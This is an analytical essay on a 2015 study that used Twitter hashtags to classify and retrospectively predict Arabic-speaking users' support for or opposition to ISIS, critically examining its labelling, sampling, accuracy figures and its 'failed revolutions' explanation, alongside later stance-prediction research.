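# FailedRevolutions: Magdy, Darwish and Weber's study of the antecedents of ISIS support on Twitter

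## What did the study ask, and how did it decide who supported ISIS?

In March 2015 Walid Magdy, Kareem Darwish and Ingmar Weber of the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha released *#FailedRevolutions*, a study of Arabic-speaking Twitter users who supported ISIS. This armed group called itself the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria and, from June 2014, just the Islamic State. The researchers sorted some 57,000 accounts into supporters and opponents of ISIS, then searched their older tweets for how the two groups had differed before taking sides. They concluded that frustration with the failed uprisings of the Arab Spring was a major source of support.

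The Arab Spring began in Tunisia on 17 December 2010, when Mohammad Bouazizi, a market seller, set himself on fire after police closed his stall. Within two months, as McKeever and Rapport recount, protests had driven out the Tunisian president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, and then Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. Little of what the protesters won survived. Egypt's army removed its elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, and the uprisings in Syria, Libya and Yemen turned into wars. ISIS grew strong in the Syrian war, and its fighters crossed into Iraq in the spring of 2014. The fall of Mosul, Iraq's second city, made the group "a central preoccupation of the global media", in the words of MERIP's *Behind the Rise of ISIS*. By the autumn the United States was bombing ISIS, and the group's supporters were spreading its videos and battle reports on Twitter.

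The three authors had studied a divided public before. Weber had published on political polarization among Egyptian Twitter users in 2013, and all three had worked on another paper about Egypt that was due out in 2015. They wrote that such studies described how two camps differed but did not explain what leads a person to join one, which they set out to examine in the ISIS study. The 2015 text is a preprint, which the authors posted themselves. Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2016) published the journal article in First Monday the following February, and a one-page abstract appeared in a 2016 proceedings volume of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The later abstracts are slightly more cautious. In the preprint, frustration with failed revolutions is "the key story that emerges". On this point, the First Monday abstract reports only that supporters had referred to failed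 uprisings far more than opponents had.

### The question, and why Twitter

Earlier research suggested that personality and circumstances would be little help in identifying future ISIS supporters. Magdy and colleagues cite reviews finding that people who join violent organizations are better educated and better off than average and show no sign of psychological disorder. Millions of people fit that description, and almost none of them take up arms. A sense of injustice did recur in the literature, so the authors looked for grievances. Their introduction describes Ahmed Al-Darawy, an Egyptian police officer who quit to join the revolt against Mubarak, later ran for office, and died fighting alongside ISIS. Friends said he was disillusioned and angry after the army moved against Morsi. The authors call him "highly prototypical", but one man's story is weak support for that claim, and it introduces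 their eventual explanation before any data.

Magdy, Darwish and Weber took Twitter users who had openly supported or opposed ISIS and found the first tweet in which each did so, the user's declaration. They asked whether anything in the tweets before it, the before period, predicted which side the user would take. This is a narrower question than why people join ISIS. They were studying ideological sympathizers, the "soil" on which violence can grow, rather than fighters. They also compared supporters only with opponents, not with the many Arabic speakers who never took a side.

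Surveys are a difficult way to study the antecedents of ISIS support. People may decline to tell an interviewer that they support a militant organization, and Magdy, Darwish and Weber thought they would speak more freely on Twitter because of its perceived anonymity. Surveys also reach few supporters. Bodine-Baron, Helmus and colleagues (2016) cite two surveys from late 2014 in *Examining ISIS Support and Opposition Networks on Twitter*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A face-to-face survey in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Lebanon found 3 percent support for ISIS, and a telephone survey of seven Arab populations found that about 11 percent had a positive view of it. At those rates, a survey of a thousand people would include between 30 and 110 sympathizers. Someone interviewed in 2014 would also have to recall what he thought in 2012, whereas a tweet from 2012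 still has its original date and wording.

### From 3.1 million tweets to 56,960 users

The authors first collected Arabic tweets by running a continuous search through Twitter's programming interface, which let outside programs request tweets. They did not filter Twitter's live stream by language because that filter worked only after Twitter had reduced the stream to 1 percent of all tweets. From the search results, they kept every tweet that named ISIS in any form. According to the preprint, this gave them 3.1 million tweets from more than 250,000 users between 13 October and 31 December 2014.

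The users come from a much shorter period. Magdy and colleagues took the 180,000 they had identified by 1 November, so anyone who first mentioned ISIS later that autumn counts in the tweet totals but not in the comparison of supporters with opponents. By 17 November, 15,000 of those accounts were no longer accessible. For each of the remaining 165,000, they downloaded up to 3,200 of the latest tweets, the most Twitter allowed, for a total of 324 million.

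How far back 3,200 tweets go depends on the user. Bodine-Baron and colleagues found that supporters tweeted about 60 times a day, and at that rate 3,200 tweets cover 53 days. In *The ISIS Twitter Census*, a Brookings Institution study of ISIS-supporting accounts in the autumn of 2014, Berger and Morgan (2015) found a much lower rate of 15.5 a day over each account's last 200 tweets, and an average lifetime total of 2,219. So the download probably held everything that many supporters had ever posted, but for the most active it may have covered less than two months, too short a period to reach back to the Arab Spring.

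The study then kept only users who had mentioned ISIS in at least ten of the downloaded tweets and had used the same form of the name, either the full one or the acronym, in at least 70 percent of their tweets mentioning it. This left 56,960 of the 165,000 users, about a third, with 123 million tweets between them. The authors labelled 11,332 of these users pro-ISIS and 45,628 anti-ISIS.

### A name as a label

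The study classified 56,960 people as supporters or opponents of ISIS based only on the name they used for the group. Full forms such as *al-Dawla al-Islamiya*, "the Islamic State", counted as support, while the Arabic acronym *Daesh* and words built on it counted as opposition.

The group's name was disputed. On 29 June 2014 it declared itself a caliphate and shortened its official name to the Islamic State, dropping "Iraq and the Levant". Using the new name in Arabic comes close to accepting the group's claim. Formal Arabic rarely uses acronyms, as Bodine-Baron and colleagues explain, and the acronym *Daesh* had a contemptuous tone to which ISIS formally objected.

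Magdy and colleagues checked how well the name used for ISIS matched the opinion expressed in a tweet. They took a random sample of 1,000 tweets for each form of the name, spread evenly over the days of collection, and had a native Arabic speaker who knew the subject label each tweet as supportive, hostile or neither. Supportive tweets praised ISIS, reported on it favourably or passed on its messages, while hostile tweets attacked it or shared unfavourable news about it. Plain reporting and spam counted as neither.

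| Form of the name in the tweet | Hostile | Supportive | Neutral or spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 1.2% | 93.1% | 5.7% |
| Acronym | 77.3% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The full name is clearly a better sign of a tweet's stance than the acronym. The acronym had become common, and people also used it to report news, to sell things under a popular hashtag, and occasionally to support ISIS. This affects the preprint's counts of 1.2 million tweets for ISIS and 1.8 million against, which are based only on the name used. If the judge's rates hold throughout, roughly 400,000 of the 1.8 million were not hostile, and about 135,000 of those were supportive.

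Labels for users should be more reliable than labels for single tweets, since a user needs at least ten tweets and a consistent habit to be labeled. But repetition only corrects for occasional slips. A news account whose house style is to use the group's full name will do so every time, so the 70 percent rule will label it pro-ISIS even if it doesn't support the group.

The authors checked the labels by having the same judge look at what 50 random users from each group had tweeted about ISIS, and all 100 labels were correct. This is good evidence that the rule was not badly wrong, but weaker evidence that it was nearly perfect, because a group with an error rate just under 6 percent would still yield 50 correct labels out of 50 about one time in twenty. That error rate would mean about 660 wrong labels in the pro-ISIS group and about 2,650 in the larger anti-ISIS group. The second figure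 is close to a quarter of the number of supporters in the whole study. Both figures are upper limits, and the true numbers may be tiny.

Reading more accounts would not have fixed the check's other weaknesses. There was only one judge, so we can't tell whether a second would have agreed, and the preprint does not mention hiding the assigned label. The judge could also see which name for ISIS the tweets used, and a judge who shared the authors' view of what that name meant would tend to confirm the label. Some cases must have been hard. One of the preprint's examples of a supporter wrote, after a joke about incipient schizophrenia, "I like ISIS, but I want to watch Chris Nolan's new movie". The same user later posted what seems, in translation, to be admiration for an ISIS execution video, so the label may well be right, but it covers a wide range of commitment.

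The anti-ISIS label is even broader, and it doesn't imply that a user was moderate or opposed jihad. Several of the preprint's sample opponents had earlier supported other Muslim rebel groups in Syria, and one was posting pictures from the Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's branch there, six days before calling an ISIS display disgusting. Others backed Egypt's military-led government, and one appears to have been a Shia fighting ISIS in person.

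Bodine-Baron and colleagues at RAND tried the same cue on a much larger scale. They gathered 23 million tweets from about 771,000 accounts between July 2014 and April 2015 and raised the threshold from 70 to 80 percent. They compared all the text written by the two sets of users, without having anyone judge individual accounts, and looked for words that appeared in one set far more often than chance would predict. Users of the full name wrote of "lions of the Islamic State" and repeated the group's motto. Users of *Daesh* wrote of "dogs of Baghdadi", after the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. But an obscene hashtag about al-Baghdadi was unusually common among users of the full name, and a hashtag asking for prayers for Daesh, which turned out to be mostly spam, was common among users of *Daesh*.

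This is useful support from a different method. It shows that the two groups differ overall, but not how many individuals were misclassified. RAND's researchers also slightly misdescribe the earlier check. They say the 77.3 and 93.1 percent figures come from tweets by users who had already met the two conditions. In the preprint, the figures come from the general sample of tweets, and Magdy, Darwish and Weber adopted the conditions because of them.

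RAND counted about six opponents for every supporter, while the Qatar study counted four. Part of the gap may come from the Qatar study's ten-tweet minimum, since RAND describes no equivalent. In the Qatar data, an average of 20 percent of supporters' tweets were about ISIS, compared with 4.5 percent of opponents' tweets, so a minimum number of mentions will exclude more casual opponents than casual supporters. The one-in-five share of supporters in the Qatar sample therefore doesn't show how common support was, on Twitter or elsewhere.

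### Who is missing

The 15,000 accounts that disappeared before Magdy and colleagues could download them were only about 8 percent of the 180,000, but they did not disappear at random. Some users had deleted their accounts or made them private. Twitter had suspended others, and it was suspending ISIS supporters in large numbers that autumn. Berger and Morgan found that the accounts with the most tweets and followers were the most likely to disappear. Magdy and colleagues accept that their sample probably leans towards "less offensive and less openly hateful users", but reply that they could still distinguish these milder supporters from opponents with 87 percent accuracy. That result addresses whether the method works on the remaining users, but not whether the missing users had the same histories.

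Suspensions also distort the data on the accounts that remained. Suspended users often came back under new names, which Wright, Denney and colleagues call a source of bias that research on jihadists had underrated. The 11,332 accounts therefore represent fewer people, by an unknown margin. Returning users also complicate the preprint's finding that nearly 32 percent of the pro-ISIS users had joined Twitter in September and October 2014. The authors note that the American bombing campaign began around then, add that other factors may be at work, and later remark that supporters seemed to join Twitter just to voice their support. Berger and Morgan also found that supporters' accounts were most often created in September 2014, the month they saw Twitter start suspending such accounts in bulk. Some of the apparent newcomers were very likely old users replacing lost accounts, with their earlier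 tweets gone.

Berger and Morgan, at Brookings, estimated that at least 46,000 accounts supported ISIS in that period, and three quarters of the supporters they profiled had set Twitter to Arabic. The Qatar study's supporters would amount to about a third of the Arabic ones if both projects defined a supporter the same way, but their definitions differed somewhat. Berger and Morgan started from known accounts and worked outwards through their network. They also warned that some supporters hid their views for fear of prosecution or suspension, and that some intelligence agents posed as supporters. A rule based on names would miss the hidden supporters and count the agents as genuine.

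The two conditions removed more than 100,000 people who either rarely mentioned ISIS or switched between the names for it. Some were surely just uninterested. Others may have been undecided or changing their views, which would make them relevant to a study of how people come to take a side. The remaining two groups mentioned ISIS often and usually used the same name for it, so they ought to be easier to tell apart than Arabic Twitter users in general.

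The fullest outside critique of this kind of data is *Studying Jihadists on Social Media* (2018), in which Parekh, Amarasingam and colleagues review how terrorism researchers had gathered accounts from Twitter. They argue that most studies never established how many of their accounts belonged to jihadists. In 2017 they built four sample datasets by starting from 47 known jihadist accounts and following their connections, and in all four the great majority of the accounts they checked were irrelevant. They discuss the Qatar study by name, working from the First Monday version, and report the same thresholds and hand checks as the preprint. They object that Magdy, Darwish and Weber validated their users "only with a small random sample size of 50", and add that a keyword search misses any sympathizer who never types the keyword.

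The criticism of the sample size is fair but not that serious, since the Qatar team checked 50 users in each group and Parekh and colleagues themselves recommend hand-coding 100 accounts per dataset. Their worrying result about irrelevant accounts comes from datasets built by following links, which brings in journalists and bystanders. It does not apply well to the Qatar study, which followed no links. They also write that studies like this one in effect assume a dataset made up mostly of jihadists, but four fifths of the users in the Qatar dataset were included as opponents of ISIS.

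Magdy and colleagues concede that Twitter users "are not necessarily representative of the general population". They could have put this more strongly. Bodine-Baron and colleagues quote figures from 2014 showing that about 6.5 percent of Saudis and 0.6 percent of Egyptians were active on Twitter, and that only about 37 percent of users in the Arab world were women. It is also unclear where most of the ISIS supporters lived, because Magdy and colleagues could match only 4.4 percent of them to a country from their profiles, compared with 24 percent of opponents.

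Magdy, Darwish and Weber defend their use of Twitter data by arguing, correctly, that people would be reluctant to discuss this subject in surveys. They also say that their findings agree with previous research, which suggests to them that the results are not "mere artifacts of a user selection bias". This second argument is weak. One of the two works they cite dates from 2005, so it predates any frustration with the Arab Spring. The other, by their own summary, found mostly anger at the United States. Both fit the broad idea that people turn to violence over perceived injustice, but they don't show that a sample of Arabic Twitter accounts from autumn 2014 is free of selection bias.

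## How did the classifier predict a user's later stance, and how accurate was it?

Magdy and colleagues used the labelled users to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to a category. The classifier predicted whether a user would later support or oppose ISIS, using only tweets from the before period. According to the preprint, it was right for 87 percent of users.

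### From a timeline to a score

In April 2014, one of the preprint's sample users posted a link about the crimes of Egypt's "military coup", with a hashtag insulting Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the former army chief who was running for president. On 17 November, the same account praised God for support for ISIS in Indonesian mosques. The researchers used as evidence only tweets from before the user's declaration of support for ISIS, which came after the April tweet and no later than the November one.

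Next they joined everything before the cut into a single document. Arabic spelling on Twitter varies because people leave marks off letters and stretch words for emphasis, as in the English "sooo". The researchers normalized the text so that such variants counted as the same word. They then treated the document as a bag of words, a list of its words, hashtags and user mentions (the names of other accounts) that ignores their order. "The army betrayed the people" and "the people betrayed the army" are therefore identical in this form.

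The list becomes a row of numbers, x, with one position for every word, hashtag or mention in the whole collection. A linear support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, gives each position a weight and adds up the result:

score = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding the results, and b is a constant. A score above zero points to a future supporter and one below zero to a future opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anti-Sisi hashtag has a weight of 0.6, #Instagram has a weight of −0.4, and b is −0.1. A user who wrote the anti-Sisi hashtag twice and #Instagram once would score 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the classifier would predict a future supporter. In the real classifier, both hashtags were among the 50 strongest for their side.

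Training finds the weights. If yᵢ is +1 for a supporter and −1 for an opponent, the program looks for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The sum adds a penalty for each user whose score falls on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side but too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which keeps the gap between the two groups wide, and C sets how much the penalties count relative to the width of the gap. Magdy and colleagues used the existing program SVM-Light with its default settings. Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can see which hashtags raised or lowered it, and Magdy and colleagues based their explanation of ISIS support on the hashtags with the largest weights.

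Zero is the natural threshold, but another may work better, so Magdy, Darwish and Weber set aside a random 10 percent of the users to tune it. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On the other 90 percent they ran ten-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing the users into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had been the test set once. No user therefore contributed to the weights used to predict their own label.

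The classifier used only tweets from before a user's declaration, which should exclude the name for ISIS that determined the user's label. But the filter for names missed some. For a second classifier, trained on tweets from after the declaration, Magdy, Darwish and Weber filtered out tweets that referred to ISIS, yet #the_state and #Islamic_caliphate_state were still among the strongest signs of support. If the same filter set the date of the declaration, some users may already have been writing about "the state" before that date. Any such leak was probably small, because none of the hashtags that the preprint lists for the earlier period is a name for ISIS. A harder problem is that a declaration is only the first tweet that reveals a user's side. Someone may have sided with ISIS months earlier without naming it, and in that case the classifier was detecting existing sympathy.

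### Which users had a usable past

Magdy and colleagues dropped 4,307 of the 11,332 pro-ISIS users because they had supported the group since creating their accounts, so there were no tweets from before they supported it. The preprint gives the number remaining as 7,225, but subtracting gives 7,025, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The difference of 200 users is too small to matter for the results. The researchers then randomly sampled an equal number of anti-ISIS users who had been active before declaring their opposition, for a total of about 14,000 users.

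The dropped accounts were 38 percent of the supporters. Many of them were probably created in the wave of September and October 2014 and had little time to build up a history. The 87 percent therefore applies mostly to people who had been tweeting about other things for a while before they took a side. The method can't predict the stance of someone who joined Twitter to support ISIS, or who came back under a new name after a suspension, because there are no earlier tweets to use. The classifier found 83.7 percent of the supporters who had such tweets. Even if that rate held for all 7,025 of them, it would have identified only about 5,900 of the original 11,332 supporters, or 52 percent.

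The preprint gives no minimum length for the before period. A user with three earlier tweets may count as much in the average as one with three thousand, though the second is presumably much easier to classify. Magdy, Darwish and Weber also did not match supporters and opponents by country or by the dates their tweets covered, so some of the accuracy could come from distinguishing Emiratis from Syrians, or tweets written in 2012 from those written in 2014.

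### What 87 percent means

| | Future supporters | Future opponents | Both groups, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.6% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| Recall | 83.7% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| F1 | 86.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% |

Precision (P) is the share of users given a label who belong to the labeled group. Of the users the classifier marked as future supporters, 89.6 percent were supporters. Recall (R) is the share of a group's members whom the classifier finds, and it found 83.7 percent of the supporters. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

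Given 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents, the classifier would correctly identify 837 of the supporters and 903 of the opponents. It would miss 163 supporters and wrongly flag 97 opponents as supporters. Its overall accuracy would be 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The equal split was the authors' choice, made "for balance", and it is a sensible way to train a classifier. It also settles what the headline number can mean. Among all the labelled users, opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one, and a program that called everyone an opponent would have been right 80 percent of the time. More important, precision depends on the base rate, the share of supporters in the population to which someone applies the classifier. If that share is s, the share of flagged users who really are supporters is

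0.837s / (0.837s + 0.097(1 − s))

where 0.837 is the recall and 0.097 is the false-alarm rate, the share of opponents wrongly flagged. The preprint does not include this calculation, but its numbers are enough to make it. For a population of 10,000 users:

| Share of supporters | Supporters flagged | Others flagged | Flagged users who are supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,185 | 485 | 90% |
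| 20% | 1,674 | 776 | 68% |
| 3% | 251 | 941 | 21% |
| 1% | 84 | 960 | 8% |

The second row has roughly the same mix as the study's labelled users, and the third matches the level of support in the 2014 survey of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Lebanon. At 1 percent support, eleven of every twelve people flagged would not support ISIS, even though the classifier would distinguish supporters from non-supporters just as well.

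All of this assumes that the two error rates carry over to a new population, which nobody has shown. The false-alarm rate comes from opponents of ISIS, but most people in a general population would be neither opponents nor supporters, and their rate could be higher or lower than 9.7 percent. Many of the hashtags that pointed to opposition were about everyday things, so the classifier might rarely flag people who tweet about food and photographs but still flag an Egyptian who hated the coup and never thought about ISIS. Raising the threshold could reduce false alarms, but the classifier would also find fewer supporters. For even half of the flagged users to be real supporters at a 1 percent base rate, with recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.7 to about 0.8 percent. The preprint reports results for only one threshold, so we can't tell how much that would reduce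 recall.

Two of the three authors soon faced this problem with real data. In *#ISISisNotIslam or #DeportAllMuslims?*, Magdy, Darwish and colleagues (2016) used tweets from before the Paris attacks of November 2015 to predict whether 44,000 American users would defend or attack Muslims afterwards, without balancing the two groups. Among users who had never mentioned Islam or Muslims before the attacks, 27,457 were later positive toward Muslims and 6,119 negative. A classifier using the text and hashtags of their tweets was 84 percent accurate, but labelling every user positive would have been 81 percent accurate. Only 58 percent of the users the classifier labelled negative were negative, and it found only 51 percent of the negative users.

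Replacing the text with the accounts that each user had mentioned, replied to or retweeted raised that precision to 79 percent, while recall stayed at 51 percent. People's interactions were therefore a better guide to their unspoken views than what they wrote. In the Paris study, Magdy and colleagues describe the ISIS work as based on content alone, but its features also included user mentions.

### Prediction in retrospect

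In the abstracts of both the preprint and the First Monday article, Magdy and colleagues put "predict" in quotation marks and add "in retrospect". They drop these qualifications in the rest of the preprint, and write in its conclusion that they "managed to predict future support or opposition of ISIS with 87% accuracy".

The researchers tested the classifier retrospectively, on users who had all gone on to declare a clear stance on ISIS, so it only had to predict which one. It did not have to predict whether someone would take a side at all, which is the harder part of any real forecast. The length of the evidence also depended on the outcome, because each user's timeline was cut at the declaration. For a user who had not yet declared a stance, an analyst would have to pick a cutoff date without knowing whether the person was a week or three years away from choosing, or would never choose.

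The cross-validation also split users without regard to time, so a classifier tested on someone who declared in early 2014 may have been trained partly on tweets that other people wrote that September, which a real forecaster would not have had. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge that early supporters might differ from later ones, but take the classifier's good performance as a sign that there were not many "temporal subgroups with vastly different characteristics". It could have performed well even if early and late supporters did differ, because the random split would have put plenty of both into the training data and the classifier could have learned to recognize each. Training on everyone who declared before, say, July 2014 and testing on those who declared later would have settled the question with data they already had.

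Magdy, Darwish and Weber suggest that a future classifier might infer the stance of users who never state a view, but they warn that working out what this "silent majority" thinks is "notoriously difficult". They cite Cohen and Ruths (2013), who tested in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* how much the published success rates for telling Republicans from Democrats depended on the choice of users.

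Cohen and Ruths applied the same kind of classifier to three groups of Americans. It correctly classified 91 percent of politicians and 84 percent of people who stated their politics in their Twitter profiles. The third group, the "politically modest", sometimes talked about politics but did not label themselves. To find them, the researchers started with 10,000 ordinary users, picked out tweets containing politically neutral hashtags, and asked five paid readers to judge each candidate from up to ten of these tweets. They kept a user only if at least three readers agreed on a party. The classifier was right about 68 percent of the 262 people in this group. When the researchers trained it on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy ranged from 54 to 72 percent.

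Modest users had a less distinctive vocabulary, and the topics of the two parties overlapped more. Even so, they were more talkative than most of the public, since only about 3 percent of the 10,000 could be labelled. The ISIS study's users resemble the self-declared partisans much more than the modest group. Cohen and Ruths's 16-point drop is large, and it came only from changing which users were classified. It shouldn't be subtracted from 87, though, because the country, the language and the question all differ.

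### Later attempts to infer what people have not said

Magdy later studied how much people reveal about their views on a subject without posting about it. In *Your Stance is Exposed!*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) took over 4,000 tweets on five topics, including atheism and climate change, and tried to predict each author's stance from the accounts they followed, the posts they liked, and the people and websites they interacted with. These signals alone predicted stance better than the best text-based system from the original competition on the same tweets, which had an F-score of 68.98. Combining them with the text gave an F-score of 72.49. A person can therefore reveal a view just by following accounts and liking posts, although the test again used only people who had posted on the topic, because there were no labels to check predictions for anyone else.

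Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of general text, have since removed the need to train a classifier for each question. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to infer Americans' party from their non-political writing, with no labelled examples. The F1 score was 0.799 for Reddit users and 0.685 for Debate.org users, where guessing would give 0.5. On single texts, the model was only slightly better than conventional classifiers. Most of the gain on Reddit came from pooling each user's texts and relying on those with the highest confidence ratings from the model. The groups were again almost equal in size. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who signal their party so openly may differ from other people.

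A user's posting history also helps a model interpret a new post. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse with LLMs* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the best of seven models went from 35.5 to 74 percent accuracy in classifying forum posts as left or right when it was given a summary of the author's other posts. The researchers split each author's posts at random, so a summary could draw on posts written after the one being classified. This is further from forecasting than the ISIS study, which used only data from each user's past.

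Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a real forecast in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* They took 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked models which of four to ten positions each user would take in a new discussion, using only what the user had written before joining it. When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made four attempts per user, the user's real position was among them only 33.9 percent of the time, because the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Prompting it for more varied answers raised this to 73.2 percent, but it then picked the right one in only about a third of those cases. These scores can't be compared with the 87 percent, because the models had around six options instead of two. They do show how much harder it is to predict what one particular person will think about something new, and even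 this test included only people who did join the discussion.

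## Does the evidence show that failed uprisings led people to support ISIS?

Hashtags about uprisings and about opposition to Arab governments helped the classifier recognize future ISIS supporters. Magdy and colleagues concluded from this that a major source of support was "frustration with the missteps of the Arab Spring". That explanation is plausible, but the hashtags don't measure frustration, and several other explanations fit the hashtags about as well.

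### What each side had tweeted about

To see what separated the two groups, Magdy and colleagues took the 50 hashtags that pushed a user's score most strongly towards support and the 50 that pushed it most strongly towards opposition. The preprint's text discusses 29 of the 50 support hashtags, and a word cloud shows the rest.

Nineteen of the 29 concern politics in seven Arab countries. Six of these concern Egypt, including Morsi's name and two hashtags for Rabia al-Adawiya, the Cairo sit-in by his supporters that security forces violently broke up in 2013. Four concern Saudi Arabia, including one for a sit-in in Buraydah and one for an opposition campaign. Others refer to the "Iraqi Spring", Libya's revolt of 17 February 2011, a Kuwaiti protest march and the Nusra Front. Of the other ten, three are about prisoners, three are about Gaza or Mali, only three are plainly religious, and one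 comes from debates with atheists.

The hashtag that most strongly predicted future opposition to ISIS was about an exhibition in Abu Dhabi. Other predictors included hashtags about Instagram and baklava from Istanbul. Most of the political hashtags that predicted opposition supported el-Sisi's camp in Egypt or the rulers of the United Arab Emirates, but four expressed sympathy with Gaza, the only cause the authors found among both future opponents and future supporters.

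The second classifier, which used tweets from after the declaration, gave a different picture, especially of the opponents.

| | Before the declaration | After the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Egypt's coup and the Rabia sit-in, Saudi and Kuwaiti protest, Libya, Syrian rebels, prisoners, Gaza | Saudi, Kuwaiti and Egyptian opposition, names for ISIS, its battles and media outlets |
| Opponents | An exhibition in Abu Dhabi, Instagram, food, the Egyptian and Emirati governments, Gaza | Rival Syrian rebel groups, the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments, Shia devotion |

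The preprint also includes tweets that five supporters posted before and after they took ISIS's side. In February 2011, a week into Libya's revolt, one of them posted that Benghazi was cleaning its streets. In September 2014, the same account shared pictures of the dead of the "Crusader Arab alliance" fighting ISIS. The user could be a disappointed revolutionary, but neither tweet mentions disappointment, and they were posted three and a half years apart.

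Another supporter shared a message in March 2013 with hashtags for jihad, the Nusra Front and the Free Syrian Army, then the best-known rebel force in Syria. Eleven months later, the same user reported that ISIS had retaken a Syrian town after the Free Syrian Army's "betrayal". This person seems to have switched support from one armed group to another, and another of the five users had also backed Syrian militants before ISIS. The user who joked about wanting to see a Christopher Nolan film expressed the clearest disappointment. In May 2012, the day after the first round of Egypt's presidential election, this user wrote that martyrs were "spitting on us".

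### Why failed protest might lead to support for violence

Magdy and colleagues had reasons from earlier research to read the hashtags as they did. They cite the psychologist Winnifred Louis, who traced the choice of violence to the beliefs that the alternatives to terrorism do not work and that terrorism can bring about social change. Someone who had believed in protest could have come to hold both beliefs after the Arab Spring. Protest and elections in Egypt had ended in a coup, and a year later ISIS was capturing cities by force.

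Other research they cite fits parts of this account. A study of twelve members of a violent leftist group in India found that they described corruption and oppression in their society and saw themselves as heroes confronting them. Work on torture suggested that harsh imprisonment encourages violence, which would explain the hashtags about prisoners. A study of Arabic discussion boards after the September 2001 attacks found that support for militants was more political than religious.

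All of this is good reason to expect some political grievance among ISIS supporters, but not grievance over the Arab Spring in particular. The preprint's background section points at least as strongly to American intervention. It includes case histories of recruits angry at the United States and a graph showing that terrorist attacks in Iraq rose steadily from 2003, the year of the American invasion and eight years before the uprisings.

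### From a hashtag's weight to a motive

A large weight means that a hashtag helped separate the two groups, but it doesn't show how many people used it. For example, if 2 percent of future supporters and 0.1 percent of future opponents had written #Rabia (these numbers are invented), the hashtag would be a useful clue because supporters were twenty times as likely to use it, yet 98 percent of supporters would never have used it. The preprint gives no such counts for the before period. Its claim that supporters "refer a lot more to Arab Spring uprisings that failed" therefore goes beyond the figures it reports. Magdy and colleagues make nearly the same claim in the First Monday abstract.

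The weights aren't a very reliable measure of interest in a topic either. The hashtag that most strongly predicted future support was Al Jazeera's Arabic tag for Gaza, while the plain #Gaza predicted opposition. Both groups evidently cared about Gaza, so the weights must reflect something else, perhaps which news channel people watched. Likewise, someone who wrote #long_live_Egypt, a slogan of el-Sisi's supporters, may have followed Egypt's upheavals as closely as someone who wrote #Rabia.

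The finding that only three hashtags were plainly religious is also weaker than it looks. The classifier used every word in the tweets, but Magdy and colleagues examined only the hashtags because these show topics more clearly. People mostly write about God and scripture in ordinary words, and a list of hashtags would not show whether those words had large weights.

Frustration is even harder to find in this evidence, because the researchers did not measure the sentiment of the tweets from the before period. A tweet about an uprising can express hope, anger, fear or just an interest in the news, and the one from Benghazi was cheerful. The researchers also did not sort uprisings into failures and successes and compare how often each group mentioned them. Tunisia, where the revolution had led to an elected government, is missing from the hashtags listed in the text. Its absence would be expected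 if failed uprisings led people to support ISIS, but it could also mean that the sample contained few Tunisians. Despite the revolution's success, Tunisians became one of the largest groups of foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq.

The Saudi, Kuwaiti and Jordanian hashtags also don't fit the label "failed revolutions" well, because those countries had protests but no revolution. Tweets against the Saudi royal family show hostility to the government, but that hostility may be much older than the Arab Spring. Magdy and colleagues group all these hashtags together as support for the Arab Spring and opposition to existing governments. "Opposition to Arab governments" would have been a more accurate label.

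The Arab Spring explanation is hardest to reconcile with what ISIS's opponents tweeted after declaring their position. Their second-strongest hashtag was the Nusra Front, and the Islamic Front, the Army of Islam and Ahrar al-Sham were also among their top 50. All were rebel groups in Syria, where the uprising had gone as badly as anywhere. People who backed these rebels had good reason to be frustrated, yet they opposed ISIS. Magdy, Darwish and Weber attribute this to ISIS's attacks on other rebels, which is a sensible explanation. But people who shared a failed uprising still ended up on both sides, so frustration alone can't explain the choice.

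The study left out people who never took a side on ISIS, so we also can't tell what share of those who tweeted about Morsi or Rabia later supported ISIS, or whether that share was higher than among other Arabic speakers. Even if most ISIS supporters had once backed an uprising, they may be only a tiny fraction of the people who did. Showing that failed uprisings led people to support ISIS would require comparing people with similar politics whose hopes had been disappointed to different degrees.

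### Country, timing and war

The hashtags may reflect nationality as much as political experience, because the researchers did not match ISIS supporters and opponents by country. Magdy and colleagues placed 753 opponents in the United Arab Emirates. The country is not among the supporters' top ten, so they placed at most nine supporters there. Emiratis may well tweet about exhibitions in Abu Dhabi whatever they think of the Arab Spring.

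The location data are thin, especially for the supporters, of whom the researchers could place only 4.4 percent. Just 21 percent of supporters had written anything in the location field, compared with 46 percent of opponents, and many entries were vague, such as "in the wide world". The authors suggest that supporters feared prosecution. Among the countries with at least ten located supporters, these had the following numbers for every 100 opponents:

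| Country | Located supporters | Supporters per 100 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | 49 | 27 |
| Yemen | 12 | 20 |
| Libya | 10 | 13 |
| Iraq | 56 | 11 |
| Jordan | 12 | 10 |
| Egypt | 39 | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 144 | 3 |

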